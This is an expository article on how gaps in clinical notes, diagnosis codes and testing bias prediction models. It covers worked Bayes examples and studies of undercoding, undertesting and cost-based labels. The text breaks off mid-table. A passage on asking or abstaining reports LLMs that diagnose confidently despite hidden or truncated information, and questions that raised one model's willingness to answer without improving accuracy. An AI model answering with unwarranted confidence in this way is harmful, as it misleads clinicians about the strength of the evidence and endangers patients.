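The admission note for the woman with heart failure does not mention her diabetes. If she had no diabetes, the note would look the same. Clinicians write down some negative findings, such as "no chest pain", but they do not list every disease a patient lacks. An omission can therefore mean that the patient doesn't have the disease, that nobody asked, or that the answer is in another hospital's files. The clinician who interviewed her may remember which it was, but a model has only the text of the note.

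A model trained to predict diagnosis codes from admission notes learns to treat missing information as evidence. In most stays where the note doesn't mention diabetes, the coder entered no diabetes code either, so the model learns to lower the probability of diabetes when the word is absent. This inference is reasonable on average, but it is wrong for a diabetic patient whose note omits the condition.

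### What a blank does to a probability

Take an invented disease that 10% of arriving patients have. Of the patients with the disease, 30% have had a blood clot in the past, compared with 5% of the patients without it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of disease once the clot is known:

(0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90) = 0.030 / 0.075 = 40%.

For a patient who has never had a clot, the same rule gives

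(0.70 × 0.10) / (0.70 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.070 / 0.925 = 7.6%.

Suppose the hospital's tool treats a note that doesn't mention clots as "no clot" and raises an alert when its estimated probability of the diagnosis reaches 15%. A patient with a recorded clot gets an estimate of 40% and an alert. A patient whose clot nobody recorded gets 7.6% and no alert, although the true probability is also 40%.

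Two hypothetical groups of 1,000 patients are equally sick. Clinicians record the past clot for 90% of clot patients in the well-documented group, who have used this hospital for years, and for 50% in the poorly documented group, who have not.

| Per 1,000 patients | Well-documented group | Poorly documented group |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Have the disease and a past clot | 30 | 30 |
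| Have the disease and get an alert | 27 | 15 |
| Do not have the disease and get an alert | about 41 | about 23 |
| Recall | 27% | 15% |
| Precision | 40% | 40% |

Even with perfect records, recall would be only 30%, because most patients with the disease have never had a clot. Gaps in the notes prevented three alerts in the well-documented group and fifteen in the poorly documented group.

This problem barely shows up in the usual checks. Precision is 40% in both groups, so a hospital that reviewed its alerts would find them equally reliable. Calibration is also similar. Among patients with no clot on record, the predicted rate of disease is 7.6%, and the actual rate is 7.8% in the well-documented group and 8.8% in the poorly documented group. Only recall, calculated separately for each group, reveals the problem. To calculate it, the hospital must know about the sick patients who got no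 alert, which requires somebody to have diagnosed them later.

Interpreting a missing entry more accurately would not help much either. A model trained on both groups in equal numbers would learn to give about 8.3% to anyone without a recorded clot. A model that allowed for the second group's poorer records would give its patients the correct 8.8% when no clot is recorded, still far below the 15% threshold. Somebody has to find out about the clot to raise the alert, so researchers have tested follow-up questions as well as statistical estimates of missing entries.

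### Random gaps and informative ones

If clinicians recorded 90% of clots in both groups, the tool would still miss patients because of the gaps, but recall would be 27% in both. The inequality in the example therefore comes from the difference in recording.

Statisticians classify missing entries by why they are missing. An entry is "missing completely at random" if its chance of being missing has nothing to do with the patient, as when a faulty server drops one entry in ten. It is "missing at random" if that chance depends only on information in the record, such as the patient's age. Analysts can correct for this second kind, but such a correction is unsafe when the chance depends on the missing value itself or on something else outside the record, such as whether the patient could afford a doctor. In practice, this problem is called informative missingness.

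A short patient record can be a sign of good health or of poor access to care. Choi, Long and Getzen (2024), in *Filling the gaps*, studied 6,070 patients in MIMIC-IV, half of whom died within a year of the period studied. Those who died had an average of 4.62 visits, compared with 3.67 for those who survived, which suggests that patients with fewer visits in emergency and intensive care records are healthier. In primary care, Choi and colleagues point out, people with little on file are more often underserved. A model that has learned from intensive care data that short records mean low risk would therefore underestimate the risk to a patient whose record is short because she could not pay for care.

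The best measurement of whose records have gaps comes from All of Us, a US research programme whose volunteers answer surveys and share their electronic health records (EHRs). *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) compared the conditions that 134,513 participants reported with those in their EHRs. For 29 of 37 conditions, the EHR was significantly more likely to lack a reported condition if the participant had delayed care or had trouble affording it. Among participants who reported high blood pressure, the diagnosis was missing for 47% of those with such access problems and 41% of the rest. On average, the EHR lacked 2.0 reported diagnoses for participants with access problems and 1.7 for the rest. Records are incomplete in both groups, and the difference between them is modest. The comparison assumes that patients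 report their own conditions correctly, which they don't always do.

The team then trained a model on EHR data to predict who would be diagnosed with type 2 diabetes in the next two years. The model used coded conditions, test results and counts of medicines, not the text of notes. Recall was 66.4% for people with no access problems, 58.2% for those who had trouble affording care and 57.0% for those who had delayed it. AUROC did not differ significantly between the groups, so a hospital that checked only AUROC would have missed the gap in recall. When the researchers added the conditions that participants had reported themselves, recall in the group that had trouble affording care rose to 69.4%. This is good evidence that missing information caused much of the gap.

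The exact size of that shortfall is less certain because only 0.6% of the 52,046 people in this part of the study, roughly 300 across all groups, developed recorded diabetes. The published margins of error, less than a point either side, look much too narrow for so few cases.

#### Deleting entries on purpose

In *Mining for Equitable Health* (2023), Getzen, Ungar and colleagues deleted varying amounts of entries from real intensive care records to imitate different levels of access to care, then measured how well models could still predict disease. They created the gaps themselves because nobody knows everything that is missing from a real record.

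Two members of the team told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that they did not delete entries at random because related entries tend to be present or absent together. If a patient receives her diabetes care elsewhere, the hospital's record will lack both the diagnosis and the insulin. To imitate this pattern, the team used a medical knowledge graph, a map of which diagnoses, drugs and tests belong together.

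Missing data harmed predictions more for groups that tend to have less access to care or to seek less of it. The harm was greater for Black patients than for White patients, and the disparities were strong in models that predicted high blood pressure and diabetes. Gaps created with the knowledge graph also did more harm than random deletion, probably because random deletion leaves related entries in the record. A model can guess at a missing diabetes diagnosis if insulin is still on the medication list, but not if both are gone. Most experiments delete entries at random, so they probably make models look more robust than they are.

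The design has an unavoidable weakness because the records already had gaps before the team deleted anything, and the size of the racial difference depends on how closely the simulated gaps resemble real ones.

Unequal gaps in patient records do not always hurt the group one would expect. *Missingness and Equity of Clinical Model Predictive Performance* (Teeple, 2023) examined how missing medical problems affected a model that guides emergency triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency. The missing problems had a small effect on accuracy for all racial groups, slightly larger for White patients than for Black patients. Triage relies heavily on the complaint and the vital signs, which nurses record for nearly everyone, so an unrecorded past illness probably matters less there than in predicting a chronic disease.

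### Facts that the software loses

A fact can be in the note and still not affect the prediction. Van Aken and colleagues cut every note at 512 tokens because the encoders they used in 2021 could not take more. Note length varied widely, with a standard deviation of 233 words, and medical terms and numbers often split into several tokens, so long notes exceeded the limit. If the sections are in their usual order, the cut removes social and family history first, then the physical examination. For a patient with ten old illnesses and twenty medicines, the mention of crackles in the lungs could be cut. This affects patients with long notes, who are often people the hospital knows well.

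The limit on input length has largely disappeared for LLMs. GPT-4o-mini accepts 128,000 tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepts a million, enough for several complete notes. The limit still applies to older encoders, which some researchers still use. Choi and colleagues took the first 512 words of each discharge summary, excluding the physical examination, and then kept only the last 512 tokens of that text for the encoder.

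Models also mishandle text that they do receive. When doctors reviewed the CORe model's output on 20 notes, they found isolated cases in which it predicted alcohol dependence from the phrase "abstinent from alcohol". A temperature above 105°F, which is life-threatening, did not raise its predicted risk of death, so the reading might as well have been missing.

CORe's AUROC was 87.10% for diseases that a note names and 82.35% for those it doesn't, which gives a rough idea of how much a missing entry worsens predictions. That is, the model ranked a patient with the disease below a patient without it in 12.9% of pairs when the note named the disease and in 17.65% when it did not, an increase of more than a third.

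That comparison did not test the effect of deleting information from notes. Diseases that notes name are often chronic, while the unnamed ones include complications that nobody could have foreseen, so some of the difference would remain even with perfect notes. On the other hand, these notes came from discharge summaries, and notes written on arrival probably leave more diseases unnamed.

Some predictions counted as wrong are reasonable given how little information the note contains. In 17 of the 20 reviewed cases, the model predicted at least one diagnosis that was missing from the patient's codes but that the doctors considered medically reasonable. The doctors often found that the note did not contain enough information to settle on one interpretation. For example, a patient with breathlessness and no recorded history might have any of several diseases. A careful doctor would list them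 all, but when a model does this, the test counts most of the list as errors.

### Damaged notes and demographic groups

Koo (2026), in *Towards Robust and Fair Next Visit Diagnosis Prediction under Noisy Clinical Notes*, tested how LLMs cope with imperfect notes. The study sampled 8,000 MIMIC-IV patients with at least two hospital visits and gave two LLMs the discharge summaries from up to five of them. The task was to predict the diagnoses at the patient's next visit, choosing ten from 46 broad categories. Patients had nine on average. Koo then damaged the notes in four ways, applying one kind of damage to each note:

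- deleting 20–30% of the laboratory values;
- copying an earlier note into the current one, as clinicians do;
- replacing 5–15% of the text with words that sound alike, such as "pane" for "pain", to imitate speech recognition;
- garbling 5–15% of the text the way a scanner does, for example "h1story".

The table gives recall, the share of the patient's actual diagnosis categories that were among the ten guesses.

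| Notes | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.9% | 36.3% |
| Laboratory values deleted | 47.8% | 36.3% |
| Earlier note copied in | 48.0% | 36.1% |
| Garbled characters | 48.1% | 36.2% |
| Sound-alike words | 48.0% | 36.4% |

Overall, the damage made practically no difference. The choice of model mattered far more, at more than eleven points.

This result is reassuring about typing errors but less so about missing history. A discharge summary that names kidney failure loses little when the creatinine value, a blood measure of kidney function, is deleted. Koo deleted only numbers, chosen without regard to the patient's access to care, so a past illness like the clot in the earlier example would have stayed in the note.

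Koo also found that results were less stable for smaller groups. Gemini's recall stayed between 47.0% and 47.3% for White patients regardless of the damage, but ranged from 47.4% to 48.3% for patients of unknown race and from 50.7% to 52.1% for Asian patients. The uncertainty intervals were also much wider for minority groups. Koo concludes that the models generalize less reliably to minority patients and that small group sizes do not explain this.

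The published intervals do not support that conclusion for race. An interval's width is roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the sample size. The sample had 5,742 White patients and 221 of unknown race, so sample size alone should make the interval for unknown race about 5.1 times as wide as the interval for White patients, and it was 5.3 times as wide. For the 1,153 Black patients, the expected ratio is 2.2 and the reported ratio is 2.1. Gemini's recall on the original notes was lowest for White patients, at 47.0%, compared with 50.4% for Black patients and 51.7% for Hispanic patients.

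The interval around recall was 2.8 times as wide for patients aged 18 to 40 as for those over 60, more than the 2.0 times that group size predicts. Younger patients probably have fewer diagnoses each, so one missed diagnosis changes their recall more. Performance also fell for some individual diseases. For cancers of the blood and endocrine system in the youngest group, deleting laboratory values reduced GPT-4o-mini's area under the precision-recall curve from 0.36 to 0.21. This drop is medically plausible because blood counts are central to diagnosing some of these cancers, but few of the 1,108 young patients can have had such a cancer.

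Koo acknowledges that the study used data from a single hospital, did not fine-tune the models on local records and never combined different kinds of damage. The study shows that average recall holds up when text is randomly damaged, but it does not settle whether minority patients bear more of the harm.

### Do LLMs tolerate gaps better than older methods?

Older statistical methods need a value in every column of a table, so somebody has to decide what to enter when a blood pressure reading is missing. An LLM can use whatever text there is, and it has medical knowledge from outside the hospital's records. Both are reasons to expect it to cope better with incomplete data.

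Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, tested this on emergency triage. The models assigned each patient one of five urgency levels, rather than a diagnosis, based on vital signs, a pain score and a short statement of the complaint. For the Boston data, the team trained the models on 10,000 MIMIC patients from 2014–2016 and tested them on 1,000 from 2017–2019, chosen so that incomplete records were properly represented. For the Korean data, they trained on 689 patients at one hospital and tested on 580 at another.

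In the table, "too low" is the share of patients whom the method assigned a less urgent level than their reference label. XGBoost is a widely used method that combines many small decision trees. The BioBERT method uses the complaint text as well as the vital signs.

| Method | Boston: correct | Boston: too low | Korea: correct | Korea: too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 58.6% | 23.7% | 45.4% | 42.5% |
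| XGBoost | 59.3% | 22.8% | 35.1% | 57.0% |
| BioBERT with a small neural network | 67.9% | 18.8% | 48.4% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 56.8% | 31.8% | 52.0% | 12.8% |
| GPT-4o with 40 similar past patients | 67.8% | 14.3% | 71.8% | 18.0% |

GPT-4o with similar patients in its prompt was far more accurate than any older method on the Korean patients, who came from a different hospital. Its reported accuracy of 71.8% may be a mistake, because the same study reports that the method gave 21.2% of these patients too high a level and 18.0% too low a level, which leaves 60.8% correct. That would still be well above BioBERT's 48.4%.

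On the Boston data, the only test designed to include incomplete records, GPT-4o with examples and BioBERT were equally accurate, though GPT-4o underestimated the urgency of fewer patients. Without examples, GPT-4o was less accurate than logistic regression and underestimated the urgency of nearly a third of patients. The Boston labels are the triage nurses' decisions, including their mistakes, so a method trained on thousands of these labels has an advantage in matching them.

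The lead has also shrunk because the older methods now score higher. *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reported 33.0% for BioBERT on the Korean data and 21.0% for XGBoost on the Boston data. The 2026 figures are 48.4% and 59.3%, while the scores for GPT-4o are unchanged, so some of the original lead came from weak versions of the competing methods.

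The study reports accuracy for complete and incomplete records together, so it does not show how much accuracy each method lost when entries were missing. The claim that LLMs are more robust is well supported for a change of hospital, but for missing entries it is plausible and only thinly supported. This robustness also describes the average patient. An LLM that copes well with a missing temperature still cannot fill in a past blood clot that nobody recorded.

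### Asking, abstaining or answering anyway

An encoder such as CORe outputs 1,266 probabilities for any note, however incomplete, and has no output for "not enough information". An LLM can write a question or decline to answer. Several recent tests measure how often LLMs do either, but none used real admission notes.

*Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) gave small open models the option to decline to answer medical questions, and they rarely used it. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, abstained on 2.7% of the original questions. On altered versions of the same questions, its accuracy fell from 69% to 53%, but its abstention rate rose only to 3.5%. Larger and newer models may behave differently.

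Counting questions and refusals is a crude measure because not every gap matters. The missing clot is worth asking about because the answer could move the patient from 7.6% to 40%, across the alert threshold, but most blanks in a note could not change any decision. *When to Stop Asking* (2026) observes that few tests evaluate whether the missing information could still change the conclusion, and that medical benchmarks for LLMs have largely assumed complete information.

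In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested a choice closer to the one a doctor faces. They showed three models from 2026 the same 50 computer-generated patients, each with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence, without telling the models how much was hidden. Each time, the model had to give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or pass the case to a clinician. In 137 of the 200 cases, at least two models chose different actions.

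Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases when a quarter of the evidence was hidden, the same rate as when it had all the evidence. Qwen 3.8 asked for another fact in 80% of cases when it had the least evidence, but also in 50% of cases when it already had all of it. GPT-5.6 Terra passed more cases to a clinician than Gemini. The same incomplete case might therefore get a diagnosis from one model and a question from another, and neither response reliably shows whether the information was sufficient.

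Yang and Wu also checked whether Qwen's questions were useful. In 105 cases where it asked, they supplied either the fact it had chosen or a randomly selected hidden one. Qwen then gave a diagnosis in 67.6% of cases after the chosen fact and 57.1% after the random one, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The share of correct diagnoses did not reliably improve. The chosen fact seems to have made the model more willing to answer without making it more accurate, which could mislead a doctor who takes a firm answer as a sign of good evidence.

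In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) tested for overconfidence by deleting the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and collecting replies from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Two clinicians independently judged whether each reply in a sample of 50 acknowledged the gap, qualified its answer or asked a question. The stricter clinician judged that 52% did, and the more lenient one 70%. By these estimates, 30% to 48% of the replies answered confidently even though half the message was missing.

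The deletions were clumsy. Of the 33 different messages in that sample, 24 broke off mid-word, 14 could still be answered, and seven asked for rewriting or paperwork, which did not call for doubt. But among the 28 replies to clinical questions that did lack necessary information, the clinicians' approval rates were slightly lower, at 46% and 68%. Afrasyab, a physician who runs the study from his own company, decided which questions belonged in that subset.

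The four LLMs that Afrasyab used as judges rated 66% to 84% of the same replies as appropriately cautious, more than the stricter clinician did. Many tests of medical AI rely on LLM judges alone, so their published scores probably understate how often models answer too confidently when facts are missing.

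## Are the recorded diagnoses that models learn from accurate and equally complete?

A model can give the wrong probability even when the admission note is complete, because it learned from the diagnosis codes of past patients, and those codes have gaps. A patient with heart failure gets the code only if a clinician tests for the disease, recognizes it and writes it down, and a coder then finds it in the record. When these steps fail more often for one group of patients than for another, the codes contain a systematic error called label bias.

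For any group of patients,

recorded rate = true rate × share of cases tested × share of tested cases recognized × share of recognized cases coded.

If each of the three steps catches 84% of the cases that reach it, only 59% of the cases end up with a code. Some patients also get a code for a disease they don't have, and the formula doesn't account for them.

### A model that fits the records perfectly

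Suppose a disease affects 20% of the patients in each of two groups, but the hospital records 90% of the cases in group A and 60% of those in group B. Suppose also that the admission notes reveal each patient's group, for instance through the type of insurance or the need for an interpreter, but contain nothing that separates the sick from the healthy. The best a model trained on these records can do is predict each group's recorded rate, which is 18% for A and 12% for B.

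| Per 1,000 patients | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 200 | 200 |
| Have the code for it | 180 | 120 |
| Predicted risk | 18% | 12% |
| Get an alert at a 15% threshold | 1,000 | 0 |

The model flags everyone in group A and nobody in group B, although the two groups are equally sick.

If the hospital audits the model against its own codes, calibration is perfect. The model predicts 18% for group A and 12% for group B, and those are the shares of each group that have the code. AUROC is 0.5 in each group, because everyone in a group has the same score. The auditors would notice that only group A gets alerts, but judging by the codes, the disease is a third less common in group B, and that could explain the difference. From the codes alone, they could not tell whether group B really was healthier.

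Real differences in recording are often smaller. Zink and colleagues found that high blood pressure went unrecorded in 47% of cases among people with access problems and 41% among the rest. If the true rate were 20% in both groups, a model trained on these records would predict 10.6% and 11.8%. Both predictions are far too low, and the shared error is much larger than the difference between the groups.

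### What coders leave out

Coders may not draw medical conclusions. *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding* (Searle, Ibrahim and Dobson, 2020) explains that a coder cannot enter a disease based on a test result alone, or one that the clinician called "possible". If nobody on the ward had written "diabetes" after the blood tests of the woman with heart failure, her record would have no diabetes code, however high her blood sugar. Coders also have to finish a minimum number of records each day.

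Searle and colleagues estimated how many codes are missing from MIMIC-III. They used software to find disease names in the lists of discharge diagnoses, which 92% of the summaries contain, and compared the results with the recorded codes. The software covered only the 400 most frequent codes. For the ten most used codes, between 0% and 35% of occurrences seemed to be missing. High blood pressure, the most common, lacked a code in 3,312 cases, or 16%. Codes for septicemia, chronic kidney disease and anemia were also often missing. These conditions are common in intensive care but are seldom the main reason for admission.

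Van Aken and colleagues later cited this estimate as evidence that MIMIC-III is "up to 35% under-coded", but 35% is the highest rate among ten codes, not the share of all codes that are missing. The estimate may also be too high or too low. A PhD student and a qualified coder checked 1,580 of the codes that the software had proposed and the hospital had not entered, and judged 88% correct, so some of the apparent gaps are not real. But the software read only one section of each summary and found only about 16% of the codes that coders had entered, so it must have missed many real gaps.

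Missed codes were more common for patients with longer lists of diagnoses (a correlation of 0.50). Searle and colleagues suggest that coders short of time miss more in complicated cases. Part of the correlation comes from the method, since a longer list gives the software more chances to find a missed code. If their explanation is right, the sickest patients have the least complete labels.

Doctors who read 20 randomly chosen cases for van Aken and colleagues found that 60% were partly under-coded, meaning the text pointed to a diagnosis or procedure whose code was absent. Because the sample was so small, the true share of under-coded cases could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. The share of codes that are missing could be much lower than 60%. A stay has about 11 codes, and if coders missed each one 8% of the time, 60% of stays would lack at least one.

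Missing codes distort the models' scores as well as their training. The doctors found reasonable "false" predictions in 17 of these 20 cases, and some of those may have been diseases that the patient had and the coder missed. A perfect detector of high blood pressure would be marked wrong in most of the 3,312 cases that Searle and colleagues found. Researchers who score a general LLM against these codes also count some of its correct diagnoses as errors.

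### Who gets tested

Recoding every chart would not recover a disease that was never tested for. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) introduced the term "disparate censorship" for differences in testing rates between groups. In statistics, a censored outcome is one that the data do not show. When a patient is not tested, the data do not show whether the patient has the disease. Researchers usually label such patients negative, because a model trained only on tested patients would apply to few others.

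A difference in testing rates may be harmless, since one group may need fewer tests. Undertesting means that patients in one group are less likely to be tested than patients in another group with the same risk. Because the undertested group's undiagnosed cases are missing from the records, a model trained on them can underestimate that group's risk. Clinicians who follow its scores then order even fewer tests for the group, and the next model is trained on the resulting records.

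Chang and colleagues also worked out when undertesting makes a model rank patients less accurately in one group than in another. They measured this with AUROC within each group and with a cross-group AUROC, the probability that a sick patient from one group ranks above a healthy patient from the other. In the invented example, sick patients in group B always rank below healthy patients in group A, so the cross-group AUROC for that pairing is 0. For sick patients in group A and healthy patients in group B, it is 1.

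If the two groups look identical in the model's inputs and have the same risk for the same inputs, undertesting creates no gap in ranking, because the model cannot tell the groups apart. In the example, with groups of equal size, it would predict 15% for everyone. The groups are unlikely to look identical in admission notes, which contain many clues to a patient's background.

If the inputs differ between the groups, the effect of undertesting depends on which group is undertested. In simulations with ten made-up patient characteristics, the AUROC gap grew steadily as clinicians tested fewer patients in the higher-risk group. When they undertested the lower-risk group, the gap never exceeded 0.01, because that group had few cases to miss.

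The third possibility is that the same inputs signal different risks in the two groups. Women having a heart attack, for example, may have different symptoms from men. Undertesting then preserves the model's ranking of patients by risk only if clinicians in effect test each group's patients in order of true risk, so that they miss the milder cases first. A clinician who orders heart tests mainly for symptoms typical of men would not do this and would miss some women at very high risk.

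These results all concern how well models rank patients. Missing positives still lower the predicted probabilities, so a fixed alert threshold can miss patients even when the ranking is equally good in both groups. The 15% in the example is too low for both groups.

#### How large the differences are

Black patients in MIMIC-IV were less likely than White patients to have blood counts, metabolic panels, blood cultures, chest X-rays and several other tests, according to the 2022 paper, but that comparison did not account for how sick the patients were. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, made a fairer comparison using emergency visits in Boston and in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They paired each Black patient's visit with a visit by a White patient of the same age and sex who had the same main complaint and triage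 score. The table shows the Boston testing rates.

| Test | White patients | Black patients | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count, before matching | 69.6% | 60.5% | 9.1 |
| Complete blood count, after matching | 63.0% | 61.3% | 1.7 |
| Metabolic panel, after matching | 63.2% | 61.7% | 1.5 |
| Blood culture, after matching | 10.3% | 9.5% | 0.9 |
| Troponin (a sign of heart damage), after matching | 17.2% | 19.3% | −2.1 |

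Most of the gap in blood counts therefore came from differences in age, complaint and urgency. The remaining differences are small, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the Michigan figures are almost the same. The troponin result is in the opposite direction, so a model that learned from it would not necessarily underestimate heart damage in Black patients.

Matching discarded about half of the Black patients' visits in Boston and four-fifths of the White patients', so the result may not hold for people with unusual complaints. The study also cannot show why the testing rates differ. Clinicians may undertest Black patients or order needless blood counts for White patients, and only undertesting would hide disease. The differences are far too small to produce the gap between 90% and 60% in the invented example. The difference in blood cultures matters most, because it amounts to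 about 8% fewer cultures and many definitions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, depend on them.

### Diagnoses made at another hospital

A hospital's records also miss what happens to its patients elsewhere. Yan (2025) measured this gap for 30-day readmissions among patients with kidney failure in a Duke University doctoral dissertation, *Outcome Observability in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Prediction Models*. Duke's records show a readmission only if the patient returned to a Duke hospital. Medicare, the federal insurance programme, covers patients with kidney failure at any age, and its claims show readmissions to every hospital.

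Yan could not link individual patients across the two sources, so the method gives more weight to Medicare patients in North Carolina who resemble Duke's patients in age, sex, race, length of stay and diagnoses. Their weighted readmission rate is used to estimate the true rate for Duke's patients. Dividing the rate in Duke's records by this estimate gives the share of readmissions that Duke recorded.

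| Patients | Rate in Duke's records | Estimated true rate | Share recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25.1% | 27.4% | 91.6% |
| Men | 24.8% | 25.3% | 98.0% |
| Women | 25.6% | 30.5% | 83.9% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 25.8% | 26.8% | 92.6% |
| Non-Hispanic White | 23.6% | 29.5% | 79.9% |
| Hispanic | 15.1% | 26.3% | 57.2% |

In Duke's own records, men and women return about equally often. By the outside estimate, women return more often by five percentage points, and a model trained on Duke's records would learn nothing of it. The records were also less complete for White patients than for Black patients, so the group with the worse labels is not always the one that has worse access to care. (The share for Black patients should probably be about 96%, which is what the two rates beside it imply.)

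The figure for Hispanic patients is the most striking but also the least certain, because it is based on 93 stays and about 14 recorded readmissions. Its margin of error runs from 31% to 84%. The two sources also cover different years, 2014 to 2018 for the Medicare claims and 2015 to 2022 for Duke's records, so some of the shortfall could reflect a change in readmissions over time, for example during the pandemic.

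Models that predict future diagnoses are fully exposed to errors from diagnoses made elsewhere. If a patient learns at a clinic across town that she has diabetes, the hospital's data will label her as not having it. The standard MIMIC task is less exposed because its labels come from the same stay as the note.

Yan also showed why an audit against the same records can mislead. In 1,000 simulated data sets, a patient's group had no effect on the true outcome but changed the chance that the hospital recorded it. A model that was not given the group understated risk equally in both groups. Adding the group made the predictions nearly correct for the well-recorded group but left them too low for the other. Measured against the recorded outcomes, however, this looked like an improvement, because the difference in calibration between the groups shrank from 0.37 to almost zero. The difference in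 AUROC stayed the same. Whether to give a model a patient's race or address therefore depends on whether that detail affects the disease or only its recording, which cannot be determined from the hospital's own data.

### Health cost in place of health need

The best-known case of a badly chosen label comes from a program for allocating extra care, not for diagnosis. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for additional nursing support and appointments. By industry estimates, programs of this type scored about 200 million people a year. The program in the study did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the next year, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

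The team compared the program's scores with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. The program predicted cost similarly for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had more difficulty getting care. Black patients were therefore sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8.

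Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the same data to predict different outcomes. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The second model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

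Doctors could override the program but did little to correct it. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if enrolment had followed the scores without regard to race.

This study measured health mostly with diagnosis codes, which have the weakness described above. If clinicians miss more disease in Black patients, the true gap was wider than the reported one. Laboratory and blood pressure readings, which do not depend on a coder, support the main finding. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

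Becker's Hospital Review reported that the manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias, finding 48,772 more chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients. According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, Obermeyer and his co-authors offered organizations free help to remove such bias. It is unclear how much progress they have made. In a 2023 interview with the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, Obermeyer said that many of the algorithms used for this purpose were still biased. He discussed the same question in *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a June 2026 podcast from the health policy organization KFF.

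Hospitals now check for bias more often, and 74% of those using predictive AI in 2024 had tested at least some of their tools for it. These tests can reveal bias in the label a tool was trained to predict only if the hospital compares the tool's scores with something other than that label. The 2019 program, for example, would have passed a test that checked only its cost predictions.

### Finding a truer reference

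Each way of checking the labels covers some of the steps between a disease and its code.

| Reference | What it can correct | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Second coding of the same notes | Coders' omissions | Diseases nobody wrote down |
| Doctors' review of the whole chart | Unrecognized and uncoded diseases | Diseases nobody tested for |
| Patients' own reports | Diagnoses made elsewhere | Diseases patients don't know they have |
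| Insurance claims | Care at other hospitals | Diseases nobody diagnosed |
| Laboratory values | Unrecognized and uncoded diseases | Patients nobody tested |
| Tests on a random sample | All of these gaps | Rare diseases, unless the sample is very large |

Coding the records a second time is the most direct check, but it is expensive. Searle and colleagues calculated that two coders who each recoded all 52,726 MIMIC-III admissions, at five minutes and $3 a document, would need about 115 weeks and $316,000. They released a cheaper "silver standard" that marks which codes their software confirmed and which it added. Insurance claims are a better record of readmissions than of diseases, because they include every hospital stay but only the diseases a clinician found.

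Random testing is the only reference in the table that includes patients whom clinicians would not have tested. The simulations by Chang and colleagues similarly depend on every patient having at least a small chance of being tested, since a model may otherwise have no test results to learn from for patients who look healthy.

For a common disease, the sample can be small. If the hospital in the first example tested 300 randomly chosen patients from group B, it would expect to find about 60 cases, or 20% with a margin of error of 4.5 points, which is clearly more than the 12% in the codes. The hospital could then estimate that it records about 60% of group B's cases and divide the model's prediction by that share, which gives 20%. For a disease that affects one patient in 1,000, the same 300 tests would find no cases about three times out of four. Random testing could therefore check the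 labels for conditions such as diabetes and kidney disease, but not for most of the 1,266 codes in the standard task, because most of them are rare.

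## Does judgmental wording in a note change what a model decides?

One clinician might write that a woman with heart failure takes her water pills most days, while another writes that she "claims" to. Both notes record the same breathlessness, swollen ankles and crackling lungs, so a program that responded only to the medical facts would give the same answer for both.

If a hospital's clinicians ordered fewer tests for patients they called "noncompliant", those patients would tend to have fewer recorded diagnoses, and a clinical language model trained on the hospital's diagnosis codes would learn to assign lower probabilities to diagnoses when the word appears. An LLM's training text also includes plenty of writing in which "claims" signals disbelief, so a note that says a patient "claims" to have a symptom could lead the model to discount it.

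Researchers have tested this by changing the wording of a note and comparing the treatment a model recommends, the patient it prioritizes or the risk of death it predicts. These experiments do not measure diagnosis, so they are only indirect evidence about wrong diagnoses.

### The same patient in two versions

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, ran the most direct test. Clinical experts on the team wrote a neutral note for each of four conditions that attract stigma: sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) caused by alcohol, and suspected fibromyalgia, a disorder of widespread pain that no blood test or scan can confirm. They then reworded up to 21 passages in each note, seven to express doubt, seven to blame the patient and seven to disparage them. They left the vital signs and laboratory results unchanged. In the sickle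 cell note, for example, "still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'"

Each note existed in 15 versions. One was neutral, five contained 1, 4, 7, 14 or 21 stigmatizing passages of mixed types, and nine contained 1, 4 or 7 passages of a single type. The team made 128 variants of each version by changing the patient's name, age, gender and race, which gave 1,920 queries per model and condition. They tested nine LLMs released between April 2025 and March 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each query, the model chose one of four actions, which the team scored 0, 50, 50 or 100.

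| Condition | 0 points | 50 points each | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
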